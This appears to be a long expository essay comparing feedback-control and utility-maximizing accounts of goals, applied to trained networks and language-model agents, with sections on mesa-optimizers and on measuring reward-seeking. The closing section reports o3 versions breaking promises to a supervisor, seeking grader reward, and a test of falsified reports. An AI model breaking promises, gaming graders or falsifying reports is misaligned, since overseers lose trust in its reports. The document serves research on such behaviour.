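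Karg, Stoll and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear-Quadratic Gaussian and Linear-Quadratic Sensorimotor Control Models*, developed an algorithm that estimates the weights in the cost function and the sizes of the noise together, by matching both the average movement and its variability. They proved that in a simpler model, where noise doesn't depend on the size of the movement, the average movement depends only on the costs. When noise grows with the movement, it also affects the average, so an observer who ignores it can infer the wrong costs. The algorithm reproduced the mean and variance of movements simulated with a known optimal controller, but this doesn't show that people are optimal controllers.

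*Computational elements of natural vision* reports an experiment that applied the same idea to people's eye movements. Participants watched for a brief event that could occur at either of two places, and learned from experience how long events lasted at each. Oddly, their performance got slightly worse over time when the events were long and easy to detect. The best model included an imprecise sense of time, variation in how long people look at one place, and a penalty for each switch of gaze. People were willing to give up about 1.55 per cent in the probability of detecting an event to avoid one switch. Given that penalty, the decline no longer looks like a mistake. Without any further parameters, the model also predicted how people's behaviour changed as they learned.

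### Whether people predict

Critics of perceptual control theory (PCT) object that people plan and predict, while a basic feedback loop responds only to its present error. Nerve signals take time, so a fielder or driver who used only feedback would always act on old information. A strict version of PCT, in which nobody ever uses a forecast, would be hard to defend. How serious the objection is depends on how often people are really predicting when they appear to be.

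Parr and colleagues use the word "prediction" in a way that can mislead. In active inference, the brain moves an arm by "predicting" the sensations the arm would produce if it were already in the new position. Reflexes then move the arm to reduce the difference between these sensations and the actual ones. They say that such a prediction need not be about the future. It acts as a reference signal, because it is compared with an incoming signal and determines where the arm comes to rest. Their theory also includes some actual forecasting, because the brain represents velocities and accelerations, which let it project a short way into the future. A PCT loop can do something similar if it perceives velocity as well as position, as in the tracking models that aimed slightly ahead of the target.

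Being ahead of a target isn't enough to show prediction either. In *Predictive and Reactive Control During Interception* (Treviño, Martín and colleagues, 2026), 53 adults were asked to catch a dot with a cursor while the dot changed direction at random every half-second. Treviño and colleagues classed control as predictive when the cursor was ahead of the dot along its line of travel, and as reactive when it was behind. People shifted between the two within single attempts. But the cursor started in the centre of a circular arena and the dot started at the edge, so if the dot headed for the centre, someone who hadn't touched the joystick would count as predicting. The researchers compared the real paths with shuffled versions that started from the same point, which is a sensible check for chance. Even so, their index only measures where the cursor is relative to the dot, which doesn't show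 how the person decided to put it there.

Hiding the dot as the cursor approached it made people's movements match the dot's future positions less well, but hiding the cursor made little difference. This suggests that people keep an internal estimate of where the cursor is. The evidence isn't decisive, because people could still feel how far they had tilted the joystick, which gave them current feedback.

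Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, provide stronger evidence of prediction. They put 12 people in virtual reality, where a ball flew towards them from 40 metres away and came down 3 metres from where they started. (They excluded one person because of noisy eye-tracking data.) Gravity was normal, 10 per cent weaker or 10 per cent stronger. The researchers' model combines what the fielder sees with the ball's size and the strength of gravity. For a ball that has just started its flight, it estimates the remaining time as

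2sv/(gθ),

where s is the ball's diameter, v is the rate at which the angle of gaze is rising, g is gravity and θ is the ball's apparent size. A fielder who assumes too low a value of g will expect the ball to stay up too long.

Changing the simulated gravity changed the direction in which people ran, as this model predicted. The best fit gave normal gravity a weight of 0.19 and the simulated value a weight of 0.81, so under strong gravity people would overestimate the flight time by about 2 per cent. A model that cancelled optical acceleration and kept the ball's bearing steady couldn't reproduce the pattern, even with extra adjustable parameters. Under normal gravity, the two models' predictions were almost identical, which explains how earlier experiments could support the optical rule. Aguado and López-Moliner didn't test Marken's optical-velocity model, so they haven't ruled out every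 controller that works without a forecast.

Their own model is also a feedback controller. It continually updates the distance to the predicted landing point and the time left, and adjusts the fielder's speed to cover that distance in that time. One could say it controls a perception, the gap between the fielder and the predicted landing point, with a reference of zero. PCT can accommodate a perception that includes a forecast, but only by giving up the claim that fielders need nothing more than simple optical variables. A fielder whose forecast is wrong will then run towards the wrong place even if the control loop is working correctly, much as a thermostat with a faulty sensor will heat a room to the wrong temperature.

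Planning several steps ahead is harder to reduce to a loop of this kind. *Computational elements of natural vision* describes an experiment in which people searched for a target in an irregular shape too large to inspect at once. They could make one eye movement in one condition and two in the other. Someone who always takes the best next look would make the same first movement in both conditions, but the participants' eye movements matched a model that plans the whole sequence. When they had two looks, they placed the first where they were less likely to find the target with that look alone, so that the two together covered more of the shape.

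Powers allowed for this kind of thinking in PCT by suggesting that people can imagine perceptions as well as receive them. But to select the better pair of eye movements, a person has to imagine several sequences and compare how well they would turn out. The maximizer model describes that comparison, and a reference signal alone doesn't explain how people make it.

### Choices without an error to correct

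Feedback needs time to act and an error that the agent's actions can reduce, and some decisions offer neither. Someone who accepts one of two job offers may have no way to correct the choice, and an observer has no way to disturb it and measure the response. The choice can still be described as picking the offer with the smaller errors relative to the person's references for salary, free time and distance from home. When one job pays better and the other is closer, this description must also specify how much of one error the person would accept for a reduction in the other, which amounts to a utility function.

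Risk creates a similar problem. Suppose one heater will keep a room at 20 degrees, while another is equally likely to leave it at 10 or at 30. A controller that compares the average temperature with a reference of 20 has no error with either heater. A maximizer whose utility falls with the square of the distance from 20 chooses the first heater, because its expected utility is 0 and the second's is −100. A PCT theorist could add a perception of risk with a low reference, but would still have to explain how much warmth the person would give up for less risk.

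The error between a person's current state and a distant goal gives them little guidance now. If a student wants to be a doctor in ten years, the error will be the same tomorrow morning whether or not they study tonight. They could control something more immediate, such as the number of pages they read each evening, and a feedback model might describe their evenings well. It would not explain why they chose to control pages rather than hours of sleep, or why they would drop the target if the medical school changed its entrance exam. To explain these choices, an observer has to know what the student expects studying to lead to and how much they want it.

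## Whether trained networks search or steer

Researchers can look inside a neural network for evidence that it compares options before acting, which they cannot do with a student choosing a career. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted. Researchers can record everything the network computes on the way to an action, change some of it and see what the network does instead. If the network compares possible plans, the maximizer model will probably describe it well, but if it only reacts to what it senses, the feedback controller may be the better model.

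### Selection and control

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) divides optimization into two kinds. A selection process tries many options, scores each one and outputs the best it found. The bad options it tried do no harm. A control process acts in the world, where it can follow only one path and every action affects the result. A program that simulates a thousand heating schedules for tomorrow and picks the one with the best score is a selection process. A thermostat is a control process because it can't undo the heating it has already done and try something else.

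The heating program has an explicit set of options and an explicit score, so an observer can measure its success by comparing its choice with a random schedule. To measure a thermostat's success, the observer has to work out what would have happened without it, and may also have to infer its goal. Demski discusses these cases:

| System | Senses and acts | Stores a target | Compares options |
|---|---|---|---|
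| Bottle cap | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Usually | No |
| Plant | Yes | Apparently not | No |
| Guided missile | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A plant is like a very complicated thermostat and can achieve complex goals without any obvious target inside it. A guided missile may have a simple model of where its target is, but it probably steers by formula, though Demski wasn't sure about real missiles. A chess program controls the game, since it can't take back a move, but it picks each move by examining many continuations. Demski notes that the best known way to build a powerful controller is to put a search inside it.

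Control also occurs inside selection. Trying an option takes computing time that a search can't get back, so a good search has to choose carefully what to try next. Demski looked for an exact definition of the distinction and found a counterexample to each candidate. A thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller, so selection can't be defined as having perfect feedback about the options. Natural selection is clearly selection, but it runs continuously and has no final result. This counts against Demski's favourite candidate, that only the final result matters in selection while every result along the way matters in control. Demski wondered whether selection and control were two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system.

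Analysing a system as both a selector and a controller can be useful. The maximizer whose model didn't include the heat pump's swapped wires selected the best output according to that model, but it controlled the temperature very badly, cooling the room to −1 degrees.

### Learned searchers and learned controllers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) counts only selection as optimization. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Training is an optimizer in this sense because it searches through possible weights. If the trained network is also an optimizer, the paper calls it a mesa-optimizer and its internal objective the mesa-objective, which may differ from the objective its programmers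 used in training.

A system's behavioural objective is the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from its behaviour. Arguably every system has one, though a bottle cap's may be only to behave like a bottle cap, much like Shah's utility function for the twitching robot.

Hubinger explained the focus on internal search in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. Suppose a network learns to solve mazes that always have a green arrow at the exit. Its behaviour in training can't show whether it is heading for the exit or the arrow, or whether it searches at all instead of following rules of thumb. The difference appears only when someone moves the arrow. Hubinger argued that one has to know what each kind of network looks like inside, for instance how simple it is, to judge which kind training is likely to produce. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that training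 mostly selects for behaviour and that researchers know little about the insides of networks. Hubinger agreed but replied that very different networks can behave identically in training.

Demski had questioned from the start whether controllers should be left out, and returned to the problem in 2020. A definition based on search may make the theory easier, because under a penalty on computing time, a faster program that has memorized the answers could replace any search. But the penalty would eliminate only learned searchers. A program like the guided missile, which has a model of the world and a target but uses a formula instead of a search, would survive any such penalty. Demski was also concerned about networks that keep getting better at a task after training has stopped and their weights are fixed. If they had learned a learning procedure of their own, they could adapt cleverly to new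 situations without ever comparing options, though Demski allowed that they might simply have learned to predict well.

### Behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

A coauthor of the 2019 paper defended its focus on search. He argued that a searcher will still pick whatever scores well on its objective in a strange situation, whereas a controller is more likely to stop working altogether. If so, a searcher has a definite goal outside its training conditions, but a controller may not. For example, a program that has learned to move up and right in mazes with the exit at the top right will get stuck against a wall if the exit is at the bottom left. It would be arbitrary to say whether its goal was the exit, the corner or the movement itself.

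The same author had fairly low confidence in this argument, because a controller might behave coherently in a very wide range of conditions. The author added that a definition based on behaviour would be better, since behaviour is what does the damage, but the team couldn't find one. In a footnote to the paper, Hubinger and colleagues say they assume that search leads to coherent objectives, but that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for them.

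The heated room example supports both doubts. A thermostat copes with unprecedented weather without any search. When the wires were swapped, the thermostat failed, and so did the maximizer whose model did not include the swap.

A critic of the search-based picture objected that a network that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't examine 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then the main difficulty is generating them, and learned habits may do that. In an unfamiliar situation, those habits might produce only bad plans, and the search would pick one of them whatever its objective.

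### What an edit can show

Suppose an engineer finds a number in an unfamiliar heating system and can change the room's temperature by editing it. The engineer could report a successful edit whichever of three roles the number plays. If it is a reference signal, the room will settle at a new temperature and the system will hold it there in any weather. If it is a price in a utility function, such as the cost of fuel, the edit will alter every decision that involves fuel. If it is an input to a fixed rule, such as a sensor reading, the system will respond only as the rule provides.

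In an early experiment of this kind, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*) studied a network that other researchers had trained to reach cheese that was always near the top right of a maze. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner. Across about 5,000 mazes, three measures of distance predicted where it would go with 82 per cent accuracy, compared with 71 per cent for always guessing the cheese. The network was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even allowing for the length of the path to it. This looks more like a response to nearby cheese than a comparison of routes.

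About halfway through its layers, the network represents the maze as 128 grids, called channels, of numbers called activations. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that tracked the cheese. They replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze and checked the network's preferred move at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. The swap changed the move in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. They then set one of the 32,768 activations to a high value, and the network often went to the matching part of the maze instead of the real cheese. The edit worked less well for places far from the path to the top right corner, and moving the real cheese worked better than any edit.

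Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations. But the channels record where the cheese is, so editing them seems more like holding a candle to a thermostat's sensor than turning its dial, although an outside observer couldn't tell the two apart. Under either interpretation, the network still tended to go toward the corner, so the channels contain at most part of what determines where it goes.

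### Plans in Sokoban networks

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Several teams have studied a type of network that runs multiple rounds of computation before each move and keeps some of its activations afterwards. Its training rewards it for solving levels but doesn't supply a model of the game.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used linear probes, which predict something from a weighted sum of a network's activations. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. These predictions traced routes for the player and the boxes, and the routes improved if the network had extra time before its first move. The team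 then designed levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probes' weights to the activations to mark the short route as unused and to point the network towards the long one.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, made similar edits on standard hard levels, changing one step of the plan at a time. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, didn't need probes, because individual channels already represented movement in particular directions.

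| Study | What the edit changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues | Player's route | 90–99% |
| Bush and colleagues | Box's route | 56–81% |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 | Direction of a box | 49% (best case 83%) |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 | Direction of the player | 7% (best case 21%) |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025 | Direction of a box | 86% |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025 | Direction of the player | 53% |
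| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025 | Immediate next move | 99% or more |

The ranges for Bush and colleagues cover the network's three layers. Random edits of similar size succeeded 4 to 34 per cent of the time. The best-case figures and the figures for 2025 count an edit as a success if it could produce any of the alternative moves, so they aren't comparable with the figures of 49 and 7 per cent.

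The highest rates are for edits to activations that lead almost directly to the output. These reveal little about goals, just as cutting the wire to a boiler reliably changes the heating without revealing the thermostat's setting. The network's behavior after an edit is more informative. In the 2024 study, when the researchers stopped enforcing a bad plan, the network usually worked out a better one and followed it, much as a controller responds to a disturbance. The plan therefore resembles the reference signal of a lower loop in PCT, which a higher process can reset. The goal of getting boxes onto targets must lie elsewhere, perhaps in the process that makes the plans.

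It is less clear whether that process is a search. The 2024 study defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the best. It found no sign that the network stored a value for each plan, and concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't search explicitly. According to the 2025 study, the network starts pieces of a route at the boxes and targets and extends them square by square until they join. Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a piece and erase it. If two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

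Taufeeque and colleagues conclude from this that a mesa-optimizer exists. The network does produce alternatives and keep one, but the 2019 definition also requires an explicitly represented objective, and the network's preference for short routes doesn't seem to be one. Training deducted 0.1 points for every step, yet the activations aren't weaker on longer routes. The network takes short routes because their pieces join sooner, and the researchers could make it take the longer of two routes by exploiting this. An observer who inferred a penalty per step from the network's choices would predict them well until something changed when the pieces joined.

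### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through future moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, switched off the search to test whether the network looks ahead by itself. They used 22,500 puzzles that the network could solve but a weaker one couldn't. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, and copied the resulting activations for one square into the network's calculation for the original board.

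This had an unusually large effect on the square where the player's following move would land, two moves ahead counting the opponent's reply. In the tenth of 15 layers, the average effect was enough to cut the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 per cent. For the most sensitive square with no obvious role in the puzzle, the equivalent drop was from 50 to 37 per cent. A probe could also predict the player's following move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained network.

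These edits damage a calculation rather than redirect it. They show that the network uses information about future moves, but Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether it compares lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found some evidence that it does. In puzzles with an alternative line of play, corrupting the squares that mattered to one line often made the network switch to the other. Cruz also found faint traces of look-ahead up to the seventh move, but the results depended heavily on the type of position.

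Even when the look-ahead finds the right move, the network may not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move ranked first in an earlier layer but not in the final output. The look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles, and the network's own estimate of the winning chances favoured the correct move in 97 per cent of them. But most of the solutions required a sacrifice, and the late layers shifted towards safer play. The training target would have put 93 per cent of the weight on the correct move, so a wrong target doesn't explain the shift. A tendency towards safe play that suits ordinary games seems to have carried over to positions where it does harm.

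To test this, Sandmann and colleagues edited the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the edit gained 519 solutions and lost 129. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to changing a weight in a utility function, because one adjustment, calculated from ordinary games, changed decisions in thousands of unrelated positions. But the network's caution seems to override the result of the look-ahead instead of contributing to it. Someone who found the look-ahead and assumed it determined the move would have been wrong about all of the 8,648 puzzles.

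### Agents that write out their plans

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A model working as an agent acts by writing commands, and it can also write out several plans, compare them and choose one. Choosing among written plans is selection in Demski's sense, and anyone can read the comparison. But the model continues from each token it writes, so writing the comparison is itself a control process. Sandmann and colleagues describe reasoning models as a learned policy that guides a search through possible chains of thought, and add that training can then build the successful chains back into the policy. A model may therefore come to make choices directly that it previously made by writing out a comparison.

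Language models also represent goals that they haven't written down. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, studied a model that writes code for a list of two to four subtasks. They found 122 attention heads, components that bring information from earlier text to the current position, whose output indicated which subtask came next. They copied this output from a model writing Python into one writing C++. At best, the second model carried out the copied subtask, in C++, in 96 per cent of cases. (Another language model judged the results and gave credit for partial matches.)

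This type of model can't simply hold a goal in memory while it writes a long passage. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that it keeps re-reading the instructions, compares them with the code so far and works on what is missing. When they changed what the heads read from the instructions partway through a subtask, the model switched to a different subtask. The instructions, the code so far and the missing part are a lot like a reference signal, a perception and an error. But the reference is in the prompt, where a user can rewrite it, as with an engineer's thermostat and unlike the organisms in PCT. Also unlike a controller, models of this size don't reliably persist when they meet an obstacle. The heads aren't the only route for the goal. The model did nearly as well when the researchers stopped all 122 heads from reading the instructions, and got much worse only when they did this to a larger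 set of 250.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a way to decode an agent's whole route from its activations, but an agent needn't act on what it represents. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested three language models, all much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, on crossing a small grid and shopping on a simulated website. The researchers trained probes to predict which available action would lead to the best outcome. On the grid, the probe was right and the model's choice wrong in 34 to 58 per cent of situations, while the reverse happened in less than 2 per cent. Since the researchers trained the probes on the correct answers, the probes may have partly evaluated the actions themselves. But the probes also did well when an obstacle made the obvious rule of moving towards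 the goal fail.

When Luo and colleagues edited the activations along the probe's direction, the models' choices changed only slightly and inconsistently. They had more success with an edit based on how the activations normally change when one action becomes better than another. They then built a feedback loop around the model, with the probe as the sensor and this edit as the output. One model's average score on the shopping task rose from 0.358 to 0.452 out of 1.

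## Testing a trained AI agent for its goal

Editing a network's activations requires access to its insides, and even a successful edit can be hard to interpret. An experimenter can also test a trained agent from outside, by changing something about its situation and recording what it does. Each kind of test relies on a model of the agent:

| What the experimenter changes | Sign of a goal | Model of the agent |
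|---|---|---|
| Only the task | Actions close to the best ones for a proposed goal | Maximizer that makes mistakes |
| The options on offer | Consistent choices | Maximizer that makes mistakes |
| What actions do | The agent changes its policy to suit | Anything that can learn the new effects |
| What the agent believes | Behaviour follows the new belief | Maximizer with separate beliefs and preferences |
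| A variable the agent may be controlling | The agent cancels the change | Feedback controller |

### Scoring behaviour against a proposed goal

The simplest approach is to propose a goal and see how well it explains the agent's behaviour. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compared two explanations for the path of a triangle through a grid of squares containing four coloured balloons. In the first, the triangle is an "agent" that heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with occasional mistakes. In the second, it is a "device" that reacts by rule to its own last move and the square in front of it. Orseau and colleagues gave the two explanations equal prior probability, then calculated how probable each made the observed path.

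When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the odds rose to about 940 to 1 in favour of "agent". When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to 1 in favour of "device". A clumsy path that took 66 steps instead of 36 still favoured "agent" by nearly 100,000 to 1, because the balloon was hard to reach and a simple rule would rarely have reached it.

This method compares descriptions of a system rather than mechanisms. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo can play well without search, and "it wants to win" describes it far more briefly than a list of its weights does. A thermostat is a borderline case because "heat when it's cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple.

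MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the two-way comparison with a score. It measures how much better an observer can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random. The observer uses the Boltzmann model and picks whichever value of β fits best. In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. If getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1, a β of 0.69 predicts exactly this rate. The score is the average gain in the logarithm of the predicted probability:

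0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. Doubling the utilities doesn't change these scores, because halving β then gives the same predictions.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative here. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. The score also depends on which utility functions the experimenter considers. Shah's twitching robot would get the maximum score for a utility function that rewards twitching. A thermostat that turns the heat on whenever the room is cold and off whenever it is warm would get the maximum score for a utility function that rewards comfort, so a high score can't be used to distinguish a maximizer from a controller.

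### Failure without the absence of a goal

A low score is also ambiguous, because an agent may be pursuing the goal badly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* addresses this by comparing the agent's behaviour with the best policy and also examining the agent's internals. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model. It received a text map of a grid and had to move to a goal square one step at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to mazes.

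The share of moves that lay on a shortest route fell from 97.3 per cent in the smallest grids to 78.7 per cent in the largest, and from 100 per cent on open floors to 66.6 per cent in mazes. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is evidence against the agent relying on a simple habit, such as always moving up and to the right.

The researchers then added a key. When the key opened a door that blocked the way, the model fetched it and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Anyone who scored the model only on whether it reached the goal would have treated these moves as random errors.

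To find out how the model represented the grid, the researchers trained probes to reconstruct the map from its activations. The probes identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation* concludes that many of the failures came from an inaccurate representation of the grid and not from the lack of a goal. Similarly, a thermostat with a biased sensor has a set point but holds the room at the wrong temperature.

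The distinction is important, but the figure is weaker evidence for it than it looks. The model had only four possible moves, and often more than one was optimal, so some of its mistakes would have been optimal even on a randomly distorted map. Across all moves, the real grid also predicted the model's behaviour better (87 per cent) than the reconstructed one (82.5 per cent). The researchers attribute this to the probes, which tended to spread the agent and the goal over several neighbouring squares. In preliminary experiments, editing the activations changed the model's moves only when the researchers edited every layer at once. So it isn't yet clear how much the model acts on the map the probes recovered.

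Another solution is to measure the agent's abilities separately. The same paper describes a 2025 measure by Everitt and colleagues that accounts for what an agent can do, and reports that goal-directedness in language models can differ from performance.

### Utility functions for language models

An experimenter can also offer a language model pairs of options and fit a utility function to its choices. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) did this with descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a fall in global poverty, and found that more capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) objected that those models only stated preferences and faced no consequences for their choices. They therefore had 20 models choose between tasks and required each model to start the task it chose.

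Wang and colleagues fitted the two-option form of the Boltzmann model, after correcting for the effect of option order on the models' choices. Models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, like sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, like inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The fitted scores imply that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14 per cent of the time. More capable models again had stronger preferences and were less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

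These regularities are real, but a utility function is a useful account of a goal only if it predicts behaviour beyond the choices used to fit it. In the heating example, the values of a degree and a pound predicted what the person would do at a new gas price. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) applies a similar standard to language models. It arranges statements into 100 "ladders" of successive tiers and compares every tier with the same 30 other statements. If a model's values are coherent, each higher tier should win more of these comparisons. The models' choices were less coherent than earlier work had suggested, and coherence seemed to depend more on whether a model reasoned before choosing than on its size.

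In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether language models would work harder for outcomes they prefer. They fitted utilities to seven models' choices about which lives to save and which policies to adopt, and these utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of further choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the work without seeing the prize.

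| Comparison | How often the first won |
|---|---|
| Preferred prize against a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make an effort against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful prize against no prize | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. That alone wouldn't rule out a maximizer, because one that loses no utility by making an effort would do its best for any prize. But the second row shows the models weren't already doing their best. The models may not have believed in the sponsor. The harmful prizes did affect their work, but Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that training had probably taught the models to avoid, so the effect may be a trained reaction rather than a weighing of outcomes. On this evidence, a fitted utility function can predict a model's choices between options very well without describing anything the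 model works towards.

Beliefs complicate these measurements, as they did for the sleeper who set the boiler according to the forecast. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) asks models for their beliefs as well as their choices, then separates the losses due to false beliefs from those due to unwanted preferences. The models did not fully maximize expected utility, so the fitted utilities are at best approximate.

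Researchers have also applied inverse reinforcement learning to language models. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs the objective that a model learned from human feedback and searches it for features that reward cheating. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) estimates a range of possible reward functions instead of a single one, which makes sense because different rewards can fit the same behaviour equally well. It narrows the range with each round of evidence and flags unfamiliar prompts for which the estimate is unreliable. But it can't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because more behaviour narrows the range only under an assumed model of how rewards lead to behaviour.

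### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) criticized Orseau's method for considering only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the flow completely, but not because that is its goal. The paper proposed that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The rock is not an agent under this definition, because it wouldn't change size to fit a wider pipe.

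In their example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. The mouse moves the way it intends with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

Suppose the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips the wrong way three times out of four. The mouse now gets the cheese only 30 per cent of the time when it tries to go right, and 70 per cent of the time when it tries to go left. A mouse that wants the cheese should switch to trying to go left once it has had enough attempts to notice the change. Kenton and colleagues give algorithms that use such experiments to identify which variables in a system are decisions and which are the objectives of those decisions.

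A thermostat fails the test, as it did when someone swapped the heat pump's wires. But Kenton and colleagues point out that designers who knew about such a change would have built the thermostat differently, so they count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, they count a trained network together with its training as an agent, though the network with fixed weights usually isn't one by itself.

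This is a good account of where simple systems get their apparent purpose, but it can mislead anyone who wants to predict what a particular network will do. For example, the program trained in mazes with the exit at the top right learned to move up and right. If its trainers moved the exit and retrained it, it would learn a new route, so the program and its training together aim at the exit. Without retraining, the program would still go to the top right after the exit moved.

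Language-model agents blur this distinction because they can adapt without any change to their weights. If the commands for left and right are swapped, an agent may learn this from its prompt or from the results of its actions, and adjust. But passing Kenton's test wouldn't show that the agent is a maximizer, since Marken and Powers's two-loop tracking model could also pass it.

MacDermott and colleagues later noted that Kenton's method requires someone to label the variables by hand and gives only a yes-or-no answer. Their own score avoids both drawbacks, but a rock can again count as goal-directed. A rock that fits the pipe gets the maximum score if the experimenter treats its size as a decision.

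### Changing what the agent believes

During training, an automated grader scores a model's output, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to get a high score will behave just like one that tries to do what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguishes the two by changing what models believe about the grader. The paper defines reward-seeking as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on these beliefs.

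The researchers trained each model further on thousands of invented news articles, memos and textbook passages that described the grader's preference as a fact. If they had stated the preference in the prompt instead, a model might have disbelieved it or recognized a test. None of the documents showed an AI acting on the preference, so the model couldn't learn the behaviour by imitation.

Their first attempts, which described one party's preference at a time, didn't work. One model, which they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law favoured a certain way of writing code. It inferred that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted that style. Højmark and colleagues therefore put two parties in conflict. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers style A and users prefer style B, and another copy learned the reverse. The measure is

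grader gap = (rate of style A when the grader prefers A) − (rate of style A when users prefer A).

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference. The styles were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks, so the model had little other reason to prefer one.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describes a check of the method on models with known goals. The researchers trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly suggested that the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader over users. The researchers argue that this model had learned its goal poorly, since the original model already leaned towards the grader.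 This is plausible, but it means the check was only partly successful.

Højmark and colleagues then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training, while the gaps between other parties changed much less. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

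A second experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then couldn't finish its task without it. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
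|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had already broken its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before reading any documents. So the documents mainly made it honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though they also said the leadership preferred a finished task. A test of whether the model falsifies reports showed the same pattern.

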